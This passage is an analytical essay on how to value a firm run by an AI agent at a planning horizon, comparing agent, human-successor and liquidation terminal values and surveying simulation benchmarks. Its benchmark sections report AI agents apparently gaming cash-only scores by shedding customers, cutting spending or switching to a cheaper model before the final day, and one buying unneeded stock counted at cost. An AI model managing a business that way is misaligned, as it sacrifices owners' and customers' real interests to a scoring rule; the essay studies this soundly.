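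*Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the fundamental result: from every state, the rollout policy does at least as well as the base policy. To see why, let the base policy be that of a typical human manager. If the human makes the decisions, then

V_H(s) = expected value of (profit_1 + V_H(s_1)) / (1 + r)

where s_1 is the state of the firm a year later. The agent chooses whatever makes the right-hand side largest. It could always copy the human, so the right-hand side under the agent's choice is at least V_H(s). The same reasoning applies a year later to V_H(s_1). Substituting that result into the first gives

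V_H(s) ≤ expected value of profit_1 / (1 + r) + profit_2 / (1 + r)^2 + V_H(s_2) / (1 + r)^2

and the substitution can continue for ever. As long as V_H stays within some limit, discounting shrinks the last term towards zero. What remains is the value of the profits that the agent actually earns, which is therefore at least V_H(s).

Suppose a human would earn 8 million a year, so that V_H is 80 million at a discount rate of 10 percent. The agent finds a way to earn 9 million in any year without changing what a successor would inherit. If it stays forever, the firm is worth 90 million, even though the agent always planned as if a human were about to take over. If it leaves after five years and a human takes over, the firm was worth 83.8 million at the start. Either way, the owner has more than the 80 million the firm would be worth under a human. Planning with V_A does not guarantee the owner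 that much if a human takes over, because the agent may build Project A, which would then be worth less than it cost.

In games, planning can add a lot to a modest base policy. Bertsekas lists rollout among the main reasons for the success of the 1996 version of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. That version looked a short way ahead and then had a simpler player continue the game for several moves. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, has a trained network that can pick a move instantly, but its picks are too inaccurate to use directly, so the program searches ahead before it moves. Both programs had the exact rules of their games to plan with, and no manager has an equivalent.

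The guarantee depends on that advantage. As *Nonmyopic Global Optimisation via Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2024) notes, the planner must know perfectly how its actions change the state. The terminal value must also be right. *Reinforcement Learning for POMDP* (2020) derives the guarantee for a terminal value equal to the base policy's true value, and gives error bounds for other cases. *Multiagent Rollout and Policy Iteration for POMDP with Application to Multi-Robot Repair* (2020) reports that rollout improves on the base policy as the estimated terminal value gets closer to that true value.

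*Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2026) gives a bound in which errors in the estimated value count only at states that can occur one step after a state the new policy visits. This is a problem for V_H because an AI agent may take the firm into states that human managers have never faced. The owner can look up how humans perform at ordinary retailers, but has almost no evidence about how they would perform at a retailer with thousands of prices that change every hour. If the agent overestimates V_H in such states, it will steer the firm towards them, and the floor can fail.

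Even with a perfect estimate, the guarantee only sets a minimum, and the agent may do much worse than it would with an accurate V_A. The owner could end up with less than that minimum if a human takes over and performs worse than V_H predicts.

### Who is typical?

The owner needs a definition of "typical" that a valuer can use. The IFRS Foundation describes market participants without naming them, and the owner could usefully follow that approach. The definition might specify a manager with ten years in the industry, on a market salary, with three months to learn the firm and access to any software that a competitor can buy. The software matters a great deal, because a human with ordinary AI tools can probably run systems that a human with a spreadsheet could not.

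An industry benchmark, such as the median profit margin of similar firms, is the easiest way to quantify this description, and the agent cannot easily manipulate it. But it contains no information about the particular firm. At the second Technicolor trial, the Delaware Court of Chancery found it unreasonable for Cinerama's expert to replace management's forecasts with projections based mainly on industry data, because management knew the company's customers and had forecast accurately in the past.

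A benchmark can also defeat the purpose of V_H. Some business simulations value a firm by multiplying its revenue by an industry ratio. If the owner does this, revenue from a system that no human can run still raises V_H, while a good manual for the next manager adds nothing. The benchmark should describe what a human would do with this firm rather than convert the agent's results into a price.

A panel of experienced managers can take the firm's condition into account by reading its accounts and procedures when they forecast what the manager in the description would earn. However, valuers have a lot of freedom in choosing their assumptions. Between the two Technicolor trials, Cinerama's expert raised his discount rate from 12.5 to 14.6 percent, which on its own would have cut his valuation by $12.12 a share. He also raised the perpetual growth rate from 5 to 7.35 percent, which added back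 $9.73, and changed his depreciation forecasts. His final valuation was $63.77, close to his original $62.75. The judge found the unexplained changes suspicious. An owner can reduce this freedom by fixing the discount rate in advance, asking for cash flows and growth separately, and using the panel's median forecast.

The panel members must also have the same manager in mind, or the rollout guarantee can fail. Suppose half of them imagine a manager who would make the firm a retailer, and half imagine one who would make it a wholesaler. Each business is worth 10 million under the manager who would have chosen it and nothing under the other manager. While the choice is open, every member forecasts 10 million. Once the agent chooses either business, the average forecast falls to 5 million, so the agent has reason to avoid choosing, even though any competent manager would choose.

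A named successor is the most concrete choice. If that person has already begun to take over, this choice also fits the Technicolor ruling best, and the owner can check the forecast by letting the successor run part of the firm for a while. But the agent may shape the firm around one person's habits, and that person may take another job. The successor also shouldn't supply the forecast, since a low figure would be easier for them to beat later.

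An owner who has chosen a successor should probably base V_H on that person. Otherwise, a panel working from a written description seems best, with an industry benchmark as a rough check. The owner should settle the definition before the agent starts work, and someone other than the agent should make the estimate.

### What an owner gives up by using V_H

V_H assigns little value to anything that only an AI can run, but the loss is limited because profits before the horizon still count in full. Suppose a version of Project A costs 10 million, starts saving 3 million a year at once and is worth 2 million to a human successor. With four years left, the savings are worth 9.5 million today and the value to the successor adds 1.4 million, so the agent builds the system. With three years left, the total is only 9.0 million, so the agent does not build it. If the owner moves the horizon forward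 every year so that it is always five years away, the agent never reaches that point. The rollout guarantee also covers this arrangement.

An agent using V_H still rejects some worthwhile projects that are slow to pay back. Suppose a system costs 10 million, saves 2 million a year forever and is useless to a human manager. Its savings are worth 20 million under V_A, but the first five years of them are worth only 7.6 million, so an agent using V_H with a rolling five-year horizon will never build it. An owner who is certain to keep the agent loses 10 million as a result, and V_A is the better terminal value for that owner.

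V_H may also lead the agent to keep the whole firm simpler than is best, with fewer products, standard contracts and procedures that a person can follow. Some of this simplicity is worth having, because a simpler firm is easier to sell and to audit. The agent also has little reason to avoid complexity that a successor can easily undo. For example, a human who inherits prices that change hourly can freeze the latest list. V_H discourages ten thousand individually negotiated supply contracts much more, because they bind the firm for years and somebody has to understand them. This roughly suits an owner who might sell, but an owner who never intends to sell pays for flexibility that has little use.

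The hardest objection to answer is that the next manager may be another AI model. The argument from a hypothetical buyer does not require the manager to be human. Under the IFRS Foundation's standard, if an asset is worth most in combination with other assets, the valuer assumes that buyers can obtain those assets too. If buyers can hire a comparable agent, they will pay for what it can do with the firm, and a value based on an unaided human is too low. V_H should then assume a typical available manager, whether human or AI.

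The terminal value under a human manager is still worth calculating because a human may be the only successor left. An owner may dismiss an AI manager because of a fault that rival models share, since developers use similar data and training methods, or because a regulator or insurer no longer accepts AI managers. A firm that no human can run would then be worth little more than the sale price of its assets.

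## The case for assuming liquidation

V_L is the only one of the three terminal values that can be estimated without forecasting how anyone will manage the firm. Estimating V_A or V_H means predicting years of decisions by an agent or by a person the owner may not have hired yet. To estimate V_L, an appraiser lists what the firm owns, finds out what such things sell for and subtracts what the firm owes. If the owner does close the firm, he or she can check the estimate against the actual sale prices.

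Under V_L, the agent also gains nothing from being the only one who understands the firm. Project A, the system that only the agent can operate, adds nothing to V_L because nobody would buy it. The agent even has some reason to keep the firm's affairs clear to outsiders, because a liquidator will struggle to collect an invoice without a record of the sale, or to get a good price for a machine with no service history.

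American bankruptcy law uses liquidation value where people have strong reasons to disagree about a firm's future. A company in Chapter 11 keeps operating while it works out a plan to reorganise its debts. *Intangible Asset Specificity* (Payne-Mann and Sloan, 2026) explains that each creditor whose claim the plan impairs must either accept the plan or receive at least as much as a liquidation would have paid. This minimum does not depend on the managers' forecasts, which may be far too hopeful.

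### Orderly sales, forced sales and the order of payment

*IVS effective 31 January 2025* (2024), the International Valuation Standards Council's (IVSC) standards for professional valuers, defines liquidation value as the proceeds of a sale that the seller has to make by a specific date. Valuers must disclose whether they assume an orderly liquidation or a forced sale. In an orderly liquidation, the seller has a reasonable time to find buyers. In a forced sale, the seller has no time to market the assets properly, and buyers may be unable to inspect them thoroughly. According to IVSC, nobody can realistically estimate a forced-sale price without knowing why the seller is under pressure. Because the reasons for a future emergency are unknown, an owner who uses V_L should normally specify an orderly sale.

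IVSC's *IVS (effective 31 January 2028) Exposure Draft* (2026) makes explicit that liquidation value is a gross amount. V_L is smaller, because the owner receives only what remains after the costs of the sale and the firm's debts. In a US liquidation, lenders with collateral have first claim on that collateral. The U.S. Code's *Distribution of property of the estate* sets the order for the rest:

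1. priority claims, which include the costs of the liquidation and some unpaid wages and taxes
2. ordinary unsecured creditors, such as suppliers
3. unsecured creditors who filed their claims late without a good excuse
4. fines and punitive damages
5. interest on all these claims since the bankruptcy filing
6. the bankrupt firm itself, and through it the owner

If the money runs out partway through paying a group of claimants, its members generally share what there is in proportion to their claims. A solvent firm can also choose to close, which *Exercising real options* calls a voluntary liquidation, and its shareholders then receive whatever is left.

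### From book value to V_L

Companies in Chapter 11 have to report what their assets would bring in a liquidation. In *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, Kermani and Ma collected about 400 of these reports from cases filed between 2000 and 2018. Specialist appraisers commonly make the estimates, assuming the company stops operating and sells everything over six months to a year. For each type of asset, Kermani and Ma divided the estimated proceeds by the book value (cost less depreciation) and averaged the results by industry. The average recovery across industries is 61 percent for receivables (money customers owe), 45 percent for inventory and 35 percent for fixed assets such as buildings and machines. Recovery on fixed assets is lowest when they are hard to move, built for one user or quick to wear out.

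The table applies Kermani and Ma's rates for wholesalers of durable goods to an invented small firm. They put the overhead costs of a liquidation at 5 to 10 percent of the proceeds, and the example uses 10 percent.

| | Book value | Recovery rate | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 1.0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Receivables | 3.0 | 72% | 2.16 |
| Inventory | 4.0 | 55% | 2.20 |
| Buildings and equipment | 3.0 | 33% | 0.99 |
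| Purchased intangibles | 1.0 | 6% | 0.06 |
| Total assets | 12.0 | 53% | 6.41 |
| Costs of liquidation | | | −0.64 |
| Debts | −4.8 | | −4.80 |
| Left for the owner | 7.2 | | 0.97 (V_L) |

*In millions.*

The assets bring in about half their book value, but the owner's share falls from 7.2 million to less than 1 million because the debts stay the same. Suppose the debts are a bank loan of 3 million secured on the receivables and inventory, 0.3 million in wages and taxes, and 1.5 million owed to suppliers. If the firm has to sell in a hurry and gets a quarter less for everything except its cash, it has 4.55 million after costs. The bank, the staff and the tax office are still paid in full. The suppliers receive 1.25 million, or 83 percent of their claims, and the owner receives nothing.

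Sales data support the published rates fairly well. For equipment in aerospace manufacturing, auctions recovered about 28 percent, against 32 percent in the data of Kermani and Ma. For construction equipment, the figures were 55 percent and about 60 percent. But a single firm's rate can differ from its industry's average. The chemical company Lyondell expected to recover 17 percent on its fixed assets, while the average for chemical firms is 24 percent. An owner should therefore pay for an appraisal of the actual assets and use industry rates as a check. An estimate for a whole line of business is also harder to check against sale prices than one for a single machine. *Investor Valuation of the Abandonment Option*, a study of British divestitures from 1985 to 1991, notes that the exit price is private information.

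An older set of rates is noticeably higher. In *Investor Valuation of the Abandonment Option*, Berger, Ofek and Swary (1995) used the proceeds US companies reported from discontinued operations and found recoveries of 72 percent for receivables, 55 percent for inventory and 54 percent for fixed assets. Those companies mostly chose what to sell. Kermani and Ma point out that voluntary sales are less likely to include specialised assets, and that their prices also reflect the least the seller would accept. The lower rates are probably the better guide to V_L, which assumes that the firm must sell all its assets.

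The recovery rates for intangible assets are in dispute. Kermani and Ma report an average of 25 percent of book value, not far below the rate for buildings and machines. Payne-Mann and Sloan object that the proceeds include brands, patents and customer lists that a firm built itself, while the book value includes little except what it bought. For example, the routes, airport slots and gates of AMR, the parent company of American Airlines, recovered 421 percent of book value. That rate fell to 89 percent once Payne-Mann and Sloan added an estimate of AMR's own spending on intangibles and some recoveries that the first figure left out. Across industries, the same kind of correction reduced the average from 25 percent to less than 3 percent.

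The correction crudely treats all research spending and 30 percent of selling and administrative costs as investment. Even so, the lower figure is the relevant one for an agent deciding whether to spend another million on a brand, because accountants would mostly record that million as an expense rather than an asset.

### The owner's option to close

An owner is free to close a firm but rarely has to. Robichek and Van Horne gave the standard rule in 1967: abandon a project when its abandonment value (what the owner would get by giving it up) exceeds the present value of the cash flows it is still expected to produce. An owner who can choose at the horizon therefore holds the larger of the two values. If a human would otherwise take over, the terminal value is

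TV_T = expected value of max(V_H, V_L)

with V_A in place of V_H if the agent would stay.

Suppose a firm is equally likely to be worth 50 million or 10 million at T as a going concern, and its assets would sell for 25 million. The average going-concern value is 30 million. But the owner will know the firm's actual value by T and will liquidate it if it is worth only 10 million, so the right terminal value is the average of 50 and 25 million, or 37.5 million. Using the liquidation value V_L alone understates this by 12.5 million, and ignoring the possibility of liquidation understates it by 7.5 million.

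The right to close a firm resembles a put option, the right to sell something at a set price, except that the sale price also moves. Berger and colleagues tested whether investors pay for this right. They found that when two firms have the same expected cash flows, the one with the higher liquidation value is worth more, and that the option is worth more when other businesses could use the assets.

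V_L is thus a floor, usually a low one. Kermani and Ma estimate that the median listed US company would bring in 33 percent of its going-concern value if it sold its assets separately. Even for companies in Chapter 11, the median is only 51 percent. Both figures are before debts are deducted. In an example by Damodaran (2016), an asset is worth 3,400 dollars after five years if it lasts forever and 2,000 dollars if the owner closes the business and sells everything.

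The floor also holds only if the owner can exit at little cost. IVSC notes that disposal can cost more than the assets are worth, which makes the terminal value negative. An agent that runs a mine, for example, should include the cost of cleaning it up in the terminal value.

### What the agent does under V_L

If the firm continues after the horizon, V_L undervalues some investments much more than others. In the three-project example, V_L is 13 million below V_H for Project B (the documented process and brand) but equal to V_H for cash, so the agent keeps the cash.

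The bias is strongest against things that no one can sell separately. Consider the earlier outlay of 1 million, which an agent with no terminal value refuses once only four years are left. If the money goes to training drivers and a liquidator would recover 3 percent of it, V_L adds only 0.02 million to the 0.95 million in receipts already counted, and the agent still refuses. Suppose the money instead buys trucks that lose a tenth of their original value each year and sell for 54 percent of the remainder, the average for fixed assets in road freight. The receipts and resale value are then worth 1.17 million with four years left and 1.03 million with three. With three or four years left, the agent therefore buys trucks but refuses to train drivers, although both investments earn the firm the same amount.

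Near the horizon, the agent can also turn what the firm already has into cash. It can cancel research, leave vacancies unfilled, or use up a brand's reputation by selling a cheaper-made product at the old price. Customers may not react until after T, and their departure would hardly lower V_L. For assets like these, using V_L is almost the same as using no terminal value.

This affects even ordinary goods. Suppose the wholesaler's inventory, which cost 4 million, would sell to regular customers for 5 million in the weeks after T, but is worth only 2.2 million under V_L. If a trader offers 3 million for all of it on the last day, the agent accepts, and the owner of a continuing firm loses about 2 million. For the same reason, it matters in business simulations whether unsold stock is valued at cost or at salvage value.

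The owner can reduce these distortions by always keeping the horizon several years away, as with V_H. The rollout guarantee then applies too, with "close the firm and sell everything" as the base policy. If the agent's estimates are accurate, the owner gets at least what an immediate liquidation would have brought. This protects the owner against an agent that might ruin the firm, but the minimum is much lower than the one V_H provides.

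### Who buys the assets

The liquidation value V_L also depends partly on management. The manager decides whether to buy standard or custom machines, how well to maintain them and how much to borrow. Someone also has to run the sale. Sorenson Communications' high estimate of its liquidation value, $323 million, included $30 million of income from operations during the wind-down.

The price also depends on how other firms are doing. Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*, argue that a distressed firm often has to sell when its industry peers are also in trouble. Those peers are the natural buyers because they can put the assets to their best use. If they are short of money, the assets sell at a fire-sale price, either to outsiders who have less use for them or to whichever rival can still pay. For example, a struggling airline is likely to be selling planes when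 other airlines can't afford them.

There is good evidence for this effect. *Does industry-wide distress affect defaulted firms* reports that creditors recover less when the industry is in distress and its surviving firms lack cash, particularly if other industries can't easily use the assets. In a 1998 study of aircraft sales, Pulvino found that financially constrained sellers sold at a 14 percent discount. Part of such a discount may reflect worse planes. Kermani and Ma cite research that attributes 9 percent lower prices for bankrupt airlines' aircraft to lower quality.

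Industry conditions have a modest average effect on recovery rates. Kermani and Ma find that recovery rates rise by 1.5 percentage points when an industry's sales growth is 10 points higher, while average recovery on fixed assets ranges from under 10 percent in some industries to over 60 percent in others. The average effect may understate the risk for firms with AI managers, because several rivals using the same model could expand at the same time, buy the same equipment and get into trouble together. Nobody appears to have measured this, but an owner could allow for it by asking the appraiser for a second estimate, assuming the main competitors aren't buying.

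### Firms for which V_L is a fair assumption

IVSC considers salvage value an appropriate terminal value only for assets that deteriorate or have a finite life, such as a mine or an oil well. It also says that one investor's intended holding period should not affect an asset's value. By the same logic, measuring the agent's profits only until T is no reason to assume that the firm closes then.

V_L is a natural choice for a single project with a known end, such as a film production, a construction venture or a restaurant whose lease is about to run out. *The Little Book of Valuation* calls liquidation value a fairly conservative estimate for firms with finite lives and marketable assets such as property. V_L also suits a fund with a fixed life. But if the fund owns whole companies, it will usually sell them as going concerns, so its V_L should use those sale prices, not the scrap value of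 the companies' machines.

In a 2023 table of methods, Damodaran pairs liquidation value with businesses built around a key person or a temporary advantage such as a patent. If no other manager, human or AI, can replace a firm's AI agent, the firm is much like a key-person business, and V_L is a reasonable estimate of its value without the agent. V_H is a better estimate for a firm that others could run.

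The remaining case is firms near insolvency, whose creditors may force a sale whatever the owner prefers. But the owner should then measure V_L before subtracting debts. Once the debts exceed the proceeds, the owner's share is zero, and further losses can't reduce it. An agent rewarded on that share has an incentive to gamble, because the owner keeps any winnings and the creditors bear the losses.

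## How simulations of AI-run businesses value the firm on the last day

Researchers usually test AI managers in a simulated business, and the simulation has to stop on some day. To score the agent, they must choose a terminal value, which is what the business is worth on that day. They mostly don't present this choice as an assumption about who runs the firm next. None of the six scoring rules compared below values the firm as if the agent kept managing it.

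### Six scoring rules

The simplest rule counts only cash. Chen and colleagues grade their subscription-software company on its cash on day 500, so the customers, reputation and product quality it has that day add nothing to its score. Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, gives a model 500 dollars and a vending machine to run for a simulated year, and ranks models by their final balance. Backlund and Petersson's original Vending-Bench (2025) instead used net worth, which included the value of unsold products.

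In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs up to four online shops for a year. Its score is the money in the bank, plus the balance on the sales platform and any revenue the platform has not yet released. Unsold stock is not counted. The paper says that in such simulations the agent "runs a going concern and is judged by its accumulated balance", and it classes them as continuing tasks, which have no natural end. By the reasoning behind partial-episode bootstrapping, an agent whose continuing task stops at a time limit should get credit for what would have come later, but this score gives almost none.

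Two other simulations count stock as well as cash. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent manages 20 vending machines for 180 days. The simulation values every unexpired product at cost, whether it is on a shelf, in the warehouse or on its way from the supplier. The agent's prompt includes this rule. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) puts eight competing firms in one market for 500 days. It counts each firm's stock at liquidation value and subtracts the firm's starting value from the total.

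The only rule that puts a value on the business itself comes from Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*. In their simulation, EnterpriseArena, an agent manages the finances of a consumer-lending company for 132 months. If the company runs out of cash, the score is zero. Otherwise it is

5 × (revenue in the last 12 months) + cash − 5,000 dollars × (number of tool calls)

A tool call here is a request for information, such as a cash-flow projection, that would take staff time in a real company. The multiple of 5 is based on typical revenue multiples for financial-technology firms.

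| Simulation | Business | What counts on the last day | Closest assumption about what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | Subscription software, 500 days | Cash | The firm closes |
| Vending-Bench 2 | One vending machine, 365 days | Money balance | The firm closes and abandons its stock |
| E-Commerce Bench | Up to four online shops, 365 days | Cash and unreleased sales revenue | The firm closes and abandons its stock |
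| CEO Arena | One of eight rival firms, 500 days | Cash and stock at liquidation value, minus starting value | The firm closes and sells its stock |
| AutoVend | 20 vending machines, 180 days | Cash and unexpired stock at cost | Somebody takes over the stock at cost |
| EnterpriseArena | Consumer lender, 132 months | Five times yearly revenue, plus cash, minus a charge for tool calls | Typical managers of similar firms take over |

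### What the rules assume about the next manager

In CEO-Bench, counting only cash comes close to V_L, the liquidation value, because the software company has no stock or machines to sell, though somebody might pay for its customer list. The online shops do hold stock. Their agent can sell it off for 10 percent of its purchase cost at any time during the year, but any stock left when the year ends adds nothing to the score. An agent that understands this rule should therefore sell off its remaining stock just before the end, even if customers would have paid full price the following week.

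Shi and colleagues value stock at cost, which removes that incentive because buying or holding a product doesn't change the score until the product sells or expires. But cost is neither a liquidation value nor a going-concern value. The recovery rates collected by Kermani and Ma show that a liquidation usually brings in far less than cost. A manager who keeps the machines running sells products for well above cost, since AutoVend assumes gross margins of 30 to 60 percent.

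The rule also gives full credit for stock that does not sell. In one AutoVend run, the model Kimi K3 repeatedly bought the same bundle of 21 products between days 136 and 169. It ordered 80 more units of one product that had not sold in that period, although it already had 2,158 unexpired units in the warehouse. Delivery took three days and the shelf life was at least 30 days, so those 80 units would still count at full cost on day 180, even though the next manager would have had to store them with the rest of the unsold stock.

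Of the six rules, the revenue multiple in EnterpriseArena is the closest to V_H, though it has the weaknesses of any industry benchmark. The multiple contributed little to the results. Han and colleagues had two finance professionals run the same company, who averaged a score of $152.2 million. Cash made up $136.7 million of that, and the remaining $15.5 million corresponds to yearly revenue of only about $3.1 million.

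Most of the cash came from investors and lenders, from whom the two professionals raised an average of 207.1 million dollars over the 11 years. The scoring formula does not subtract debt, so any unspent money from a loan still outstanding in the last month would raise the score. It also counts new shareholders' money in full, although they then own part of the firm. A valuer working for the original owner would subtract both the debt and the new shareholders' stake.

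EnterpriseArena also provides little evidence of how an agent responds to a multiple. Its system prompt includes an instruction to keep the company solvent but does not mention the multiple. The agent can only raise money, close the books or wait, so it has few ways to inflate revenue. Only 16 percent of the language models' runs reached the last month, when the multiple applies.

### How agents behaved near the end

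In CEO-Bench, the agent knows that only cash on day 500 counts. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 of its best run, and Claude Fable 5 planned deep cuts to operations spending for the last five weeks. Claude Opus 4.8 gained many customers early, then switched to what Chen and colleagues call harvesting. It lost every customer around the middle of the run and finished with $2.4 million.

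Fable 5's plan also saves money in a less obvious way, by switching the product to a cheaper AI model in the week ending on day 490. Only 325 of the company's roughly 7,000 customers were due to renew that week, and the plan assumes that 92 percent of them would leave. By the plan's figures, the switch saves about 130,000 dollars in computing and loses about 40,000 in renewals. Customers in this simulation pay every 30 days, so anyone who renewed that week would not have paid again until after day 500. The score therefore counts only the first missed payment from each lost customer.

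This behaviour fits a cash-only score, but no experiment has varied the terminal rule, so we can't tell how much of it the rule caused. Sol had no customers for the last 80 days, long enough for each former customer to have paid at least twice more. If they were profitable, an agent maximising cash on day 500 would have kept them until the final month. The scoring rule explains why ending without customers didn't lower Sol's score, but it doesn't explain why Sol had none so early, and it explains Opus 4.8's mid-run loss even less well.

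Competition is a plausible alternative explanation. Rival firms in CEO-Bench periodically raise the quality that customers expect, by larger amounts as the run goes on. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor in tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the task became much easier. In an analysis written on day 231, Opus 4.8 found that about 13,700 of the roughly 16,000 customers whose renewals it examined had cancelled, which suggests a collapse rather than an orderly harvest. But earlier spending cuts may have driven those customers away, so the two explanations can both be true.

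The customers may also no longer have been worth keeping. In Fable 5's plan, the average customer pays about 167 dollars a month and uses about 150 dollars of computing at the higher model tier. The company had 12.59 million dollars on day 469 and 12.63 million at the end, so 7,000 customers added only about 43,000 dollars in a month, even with the planned cuts. Letting such customers go barely lowers any terminal value based on the cash they bring in.

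A revenue multiple would give a very different answer. Those customers owed about 1.18 million dollars at their next monthly renewal, or roughly 14 million a year. A multiple of five would value the business at about 71 million dollars, even though it barely covered its costs. A better manager might have earned more from the same customers, for instance by serving them with a cheaper model they would accept, so the low profit is not enough to determine what the business was worth. But an agent whose terminal value was a revenue multiple would have had a strong reason to keep every customer, profitable or not.

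Agents may manage worse as a run goes on. In AutoVend, Shi and colleagues compared days 16 to 45 with days 136 to 165 and found that assets grew more slowly in the later period in 13 of 15 runs. The later period ended two weeks before the simulation did, and the score gave credit for stock, so the slowdown cannot be the result of counting only cash at the end. Changes in demand and in the stock the agents held could explain some of it.

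For each model, Chen and colleagues describe in detail the CEO-Bench run, out of three, that ended with the most cash. This selection favours runs in which the agent converted the business into cash. Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190, so they have no endgame.

Agents in E-Commerce Bench may also wind down their shops before the end. When a shop ships an order, the revenue takes nine days to reach its platform balance. The score includes this pending revenue, but according to the prompt, only the bank and platform balances will count. If the agent believes the prompt, it has a reason to stop shipping nine days before the end, because it pays for shipping immediately. In 11 of 90 runs, Fan and colleagues found orders cancelled during the last two weeks for missing the shipping deadline, which they connect with a year-end wind-down.

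The evidence is weak, however. The simulator cancels any order that hasn't shipped when the year ends, so some of the 11 runs may not involve neglect. Cancellations were also more common in the first two weeks, when they occurred in 21 runs. Inexperience seems to have caused more missed deadlines than the approaching end of the year.

### Scoring the same runs without stock

Yan and colleagues come closest to testing a terminal rule. They recalculated all 216 company results in CEO Arena without the liquidation value of the stock, and the ranking of the nine managers stayed the same. Each agent's average effect on the whole market also kept its sign.

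This is useful evidence that leftover stock did not decide who won. But the recalculation only changed the scores of finished runs. An agent that knew from the start that stock would count for nothing might have ordered less in the last weeks, or cut prices to clear its shelves. The check also left out everything that neither version counts, including the capacity, product improvements and customer awareness that firms in CEO Arena can build. Some research projects typically take 150 days, so an agent that starts one in the last five months will probably get no credit for it under either version.

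### Replacing the agent with a fixed rule

Yan and colleagues also measured what each agent contributes by replacing it. They ran the market with a language model managing each of the eight firms, then ran it again with a fixed operating rule in place of one model. The firm, the economic conditions and the other seven managers stayed the same, so the difference between the two results is what the firm gained or lost by having the agent.

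| Agent | Gain for its own firm over the fixed rule | Combined effect on the seven rivals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 132 | −221 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 116 | 350 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23 | 134 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14 | −98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −53 | 109 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −55 | −518 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −327 | −131 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −460 | −180 |

*Thousands of dollars, averaged over three runs, from Yan and colleagues. Each firm started with 500,000 dollars in cash.*

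This comparison almost measures the replacement gap, with a fixed rule in place of the human manager, but the manager changes on the first day instead of the last. The results show who would have run the firm better for 500 days, but not what the firm would be worth to a successor after the agent had shaped it. Half of the agents did worse than the rule. For the firms they ran, the replacement gap would probably have been negative, and a terminal value that assumed the agent stayed on would have been the lowest of the going-concern values.

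The last column also matters to a successor, because rivals changed their prices and spending in response to each manager. Sol's rivals lost more revenue than they saved, so Sol's successor would inherit weakened competitors, while Astra's would face stronger ones. Neither effect appears in the firm's cash or stock.

In CEO-Bench, a simple policy with fixed rules finished with 15.76 million dollars, more than any language model. Chen and colleagues wrote the policy, which sets prices once, concentrates on one group of customers and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. They picked it from 24 versions they tried in the same simulated market, an advantage the models lacked.

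The policy has no instructions for the end of the run. As long as it has more than 100,000 dollars, it spends about 7,000 dollars a day on development and advertising, up to day 500. Even if everything it spent this way in the last 30 days was wasted, the loss was about 209,000 dollars, or 1.3 percent of the final balance. Running the company competently was worth far more than a well-timed wind-down. Differences in general ability can easily hide the effect of a terminal rule, which is another reason for caution about the models' endings.

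Newer models compare better with fixed rules. In AutoVend, GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of 309,000 yuan, against 211,000 for a rule based on standard inventory formulas, and beat the rule in all three of its runs. The other four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3, did not beat it in any of their 12 runs. The choice of terminal value matters more when the agent is a better manager, because the owner loses more by replacing it.

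### An experiment that would vary the terminal value

Researchers could test the effect of the terminal value with a simulator they already have. CEO-Bench would be suitable. The same model would run the same company under three sets of instructions, each of which adds something different to its cash on day 500:

- V_A: the profits that the agent itself earns after day 500
- V_H: the profits that a successor earns after day 500
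- V_L: whatever the company's assets would sell for on day 500

In CEO-Bench, the third version is the existing cash score, because the company has nothing else to sell. Nobody has to estimate the other two in advance, because the simulation can keep running and produce the profits.

On day 500, the researchers would save each company and run copies of it through three futures, whatever its instructions were: the agent stays, a successor takes over, or the company closes. This is impossible with a real firm, which has only one future. The nine combinations of instructions and futures would show how much each terminal value costs the company when its assumption is wrong.

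The useful comparison is between companies that face the same future. If the instructions matter, companies built under V_H should earn more than those built under V_A after a handover, and less if the agent stays. Companies built under V_L should have the most cash on day 500 and the fewest customers. If all three groups look alike, either the terminal value doesn't affect the model's decisions or the model manages too erratically for the effect to show.

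Having people take over the companies would test V_H most convincingly. The two finance professionals in EnterpriseArena each completed all 132 simulated months, so people can manage a company through this kind of interface. Because their time is expensive, people could take over a sample of the companies and a fixed rule could run the rest, though the rule can't read instructions or learn from the agent's records.

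Chen and colleagues already have the agent keep such records. Their software clears the agent's history at the start of each simulated week and keeps only a memory file that the agent edits. The researchers could give this file to half of the human successors and withhold it from the rest. The difference in profit between the two groups would measure how much the agent's notes help the next manager.

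The continuation needs to end on a day the successor can't predict. Otherwise the successor could wind the company down for the last day, and the original problem would return 500 days later. The simulator could have a 1 percent chance of stopping each day after day 500. No manager could then prepare for a known date, and later profits would count for less, much as they do at a discount rate of about 1 percent a day.

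Noise is the main practical difficulty. One of Sol's three runs earned $11.3 million and the other two went bankrupt, so three runs per version would show almost nothing. Starting every version from a copy of the same healthy company, saved before its customers begin to leave, would remove the luck of the early months and leave more companies operating at the handover. The software around the model also has to stay the same, since Chen and colleagues found that switching Fable 5 to Claude Code and Sol to Codex made the results much worse.

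Model use cost $265 in Fable 5's best run and $153 in Sol's. At those rates, 20 full runs of each version would cost roughly $9,000 to $16,000, not counting the handovers.

An experiment like this would test agents that learn about the terminal value from their instructions. A developer might instead train an agent on the scores, which would reward any behaviour that raises them, including behaviour the agent would never have chosen from the instructions alone. So even if the three versions made no difference to an instructed agent, the experiment would need repeating with a trained one.

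## How much a change of manager alters a firm's value

If V_A and V_H were almost equal for every firm, an owner's choice between them would hardly matter. No one appears to have measured the replacement gap for a real firm run by an AI agent. Economists have measured something close to it for human managers by studying what happens to firms when a manager dies, falls ill or moves to another firm.

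### Sudden deaths

Boards often dismiss a manager when the firm is already in trouble, so a change in value after a dismissal may have little to do with the manager. A sudden death is more informative because nobody chose the date. The share price then moves by the difference investors expect between the firm's value under the dead manager and under the successor, including pay and the cost of the transition. A fall means the replacement gap was positive.

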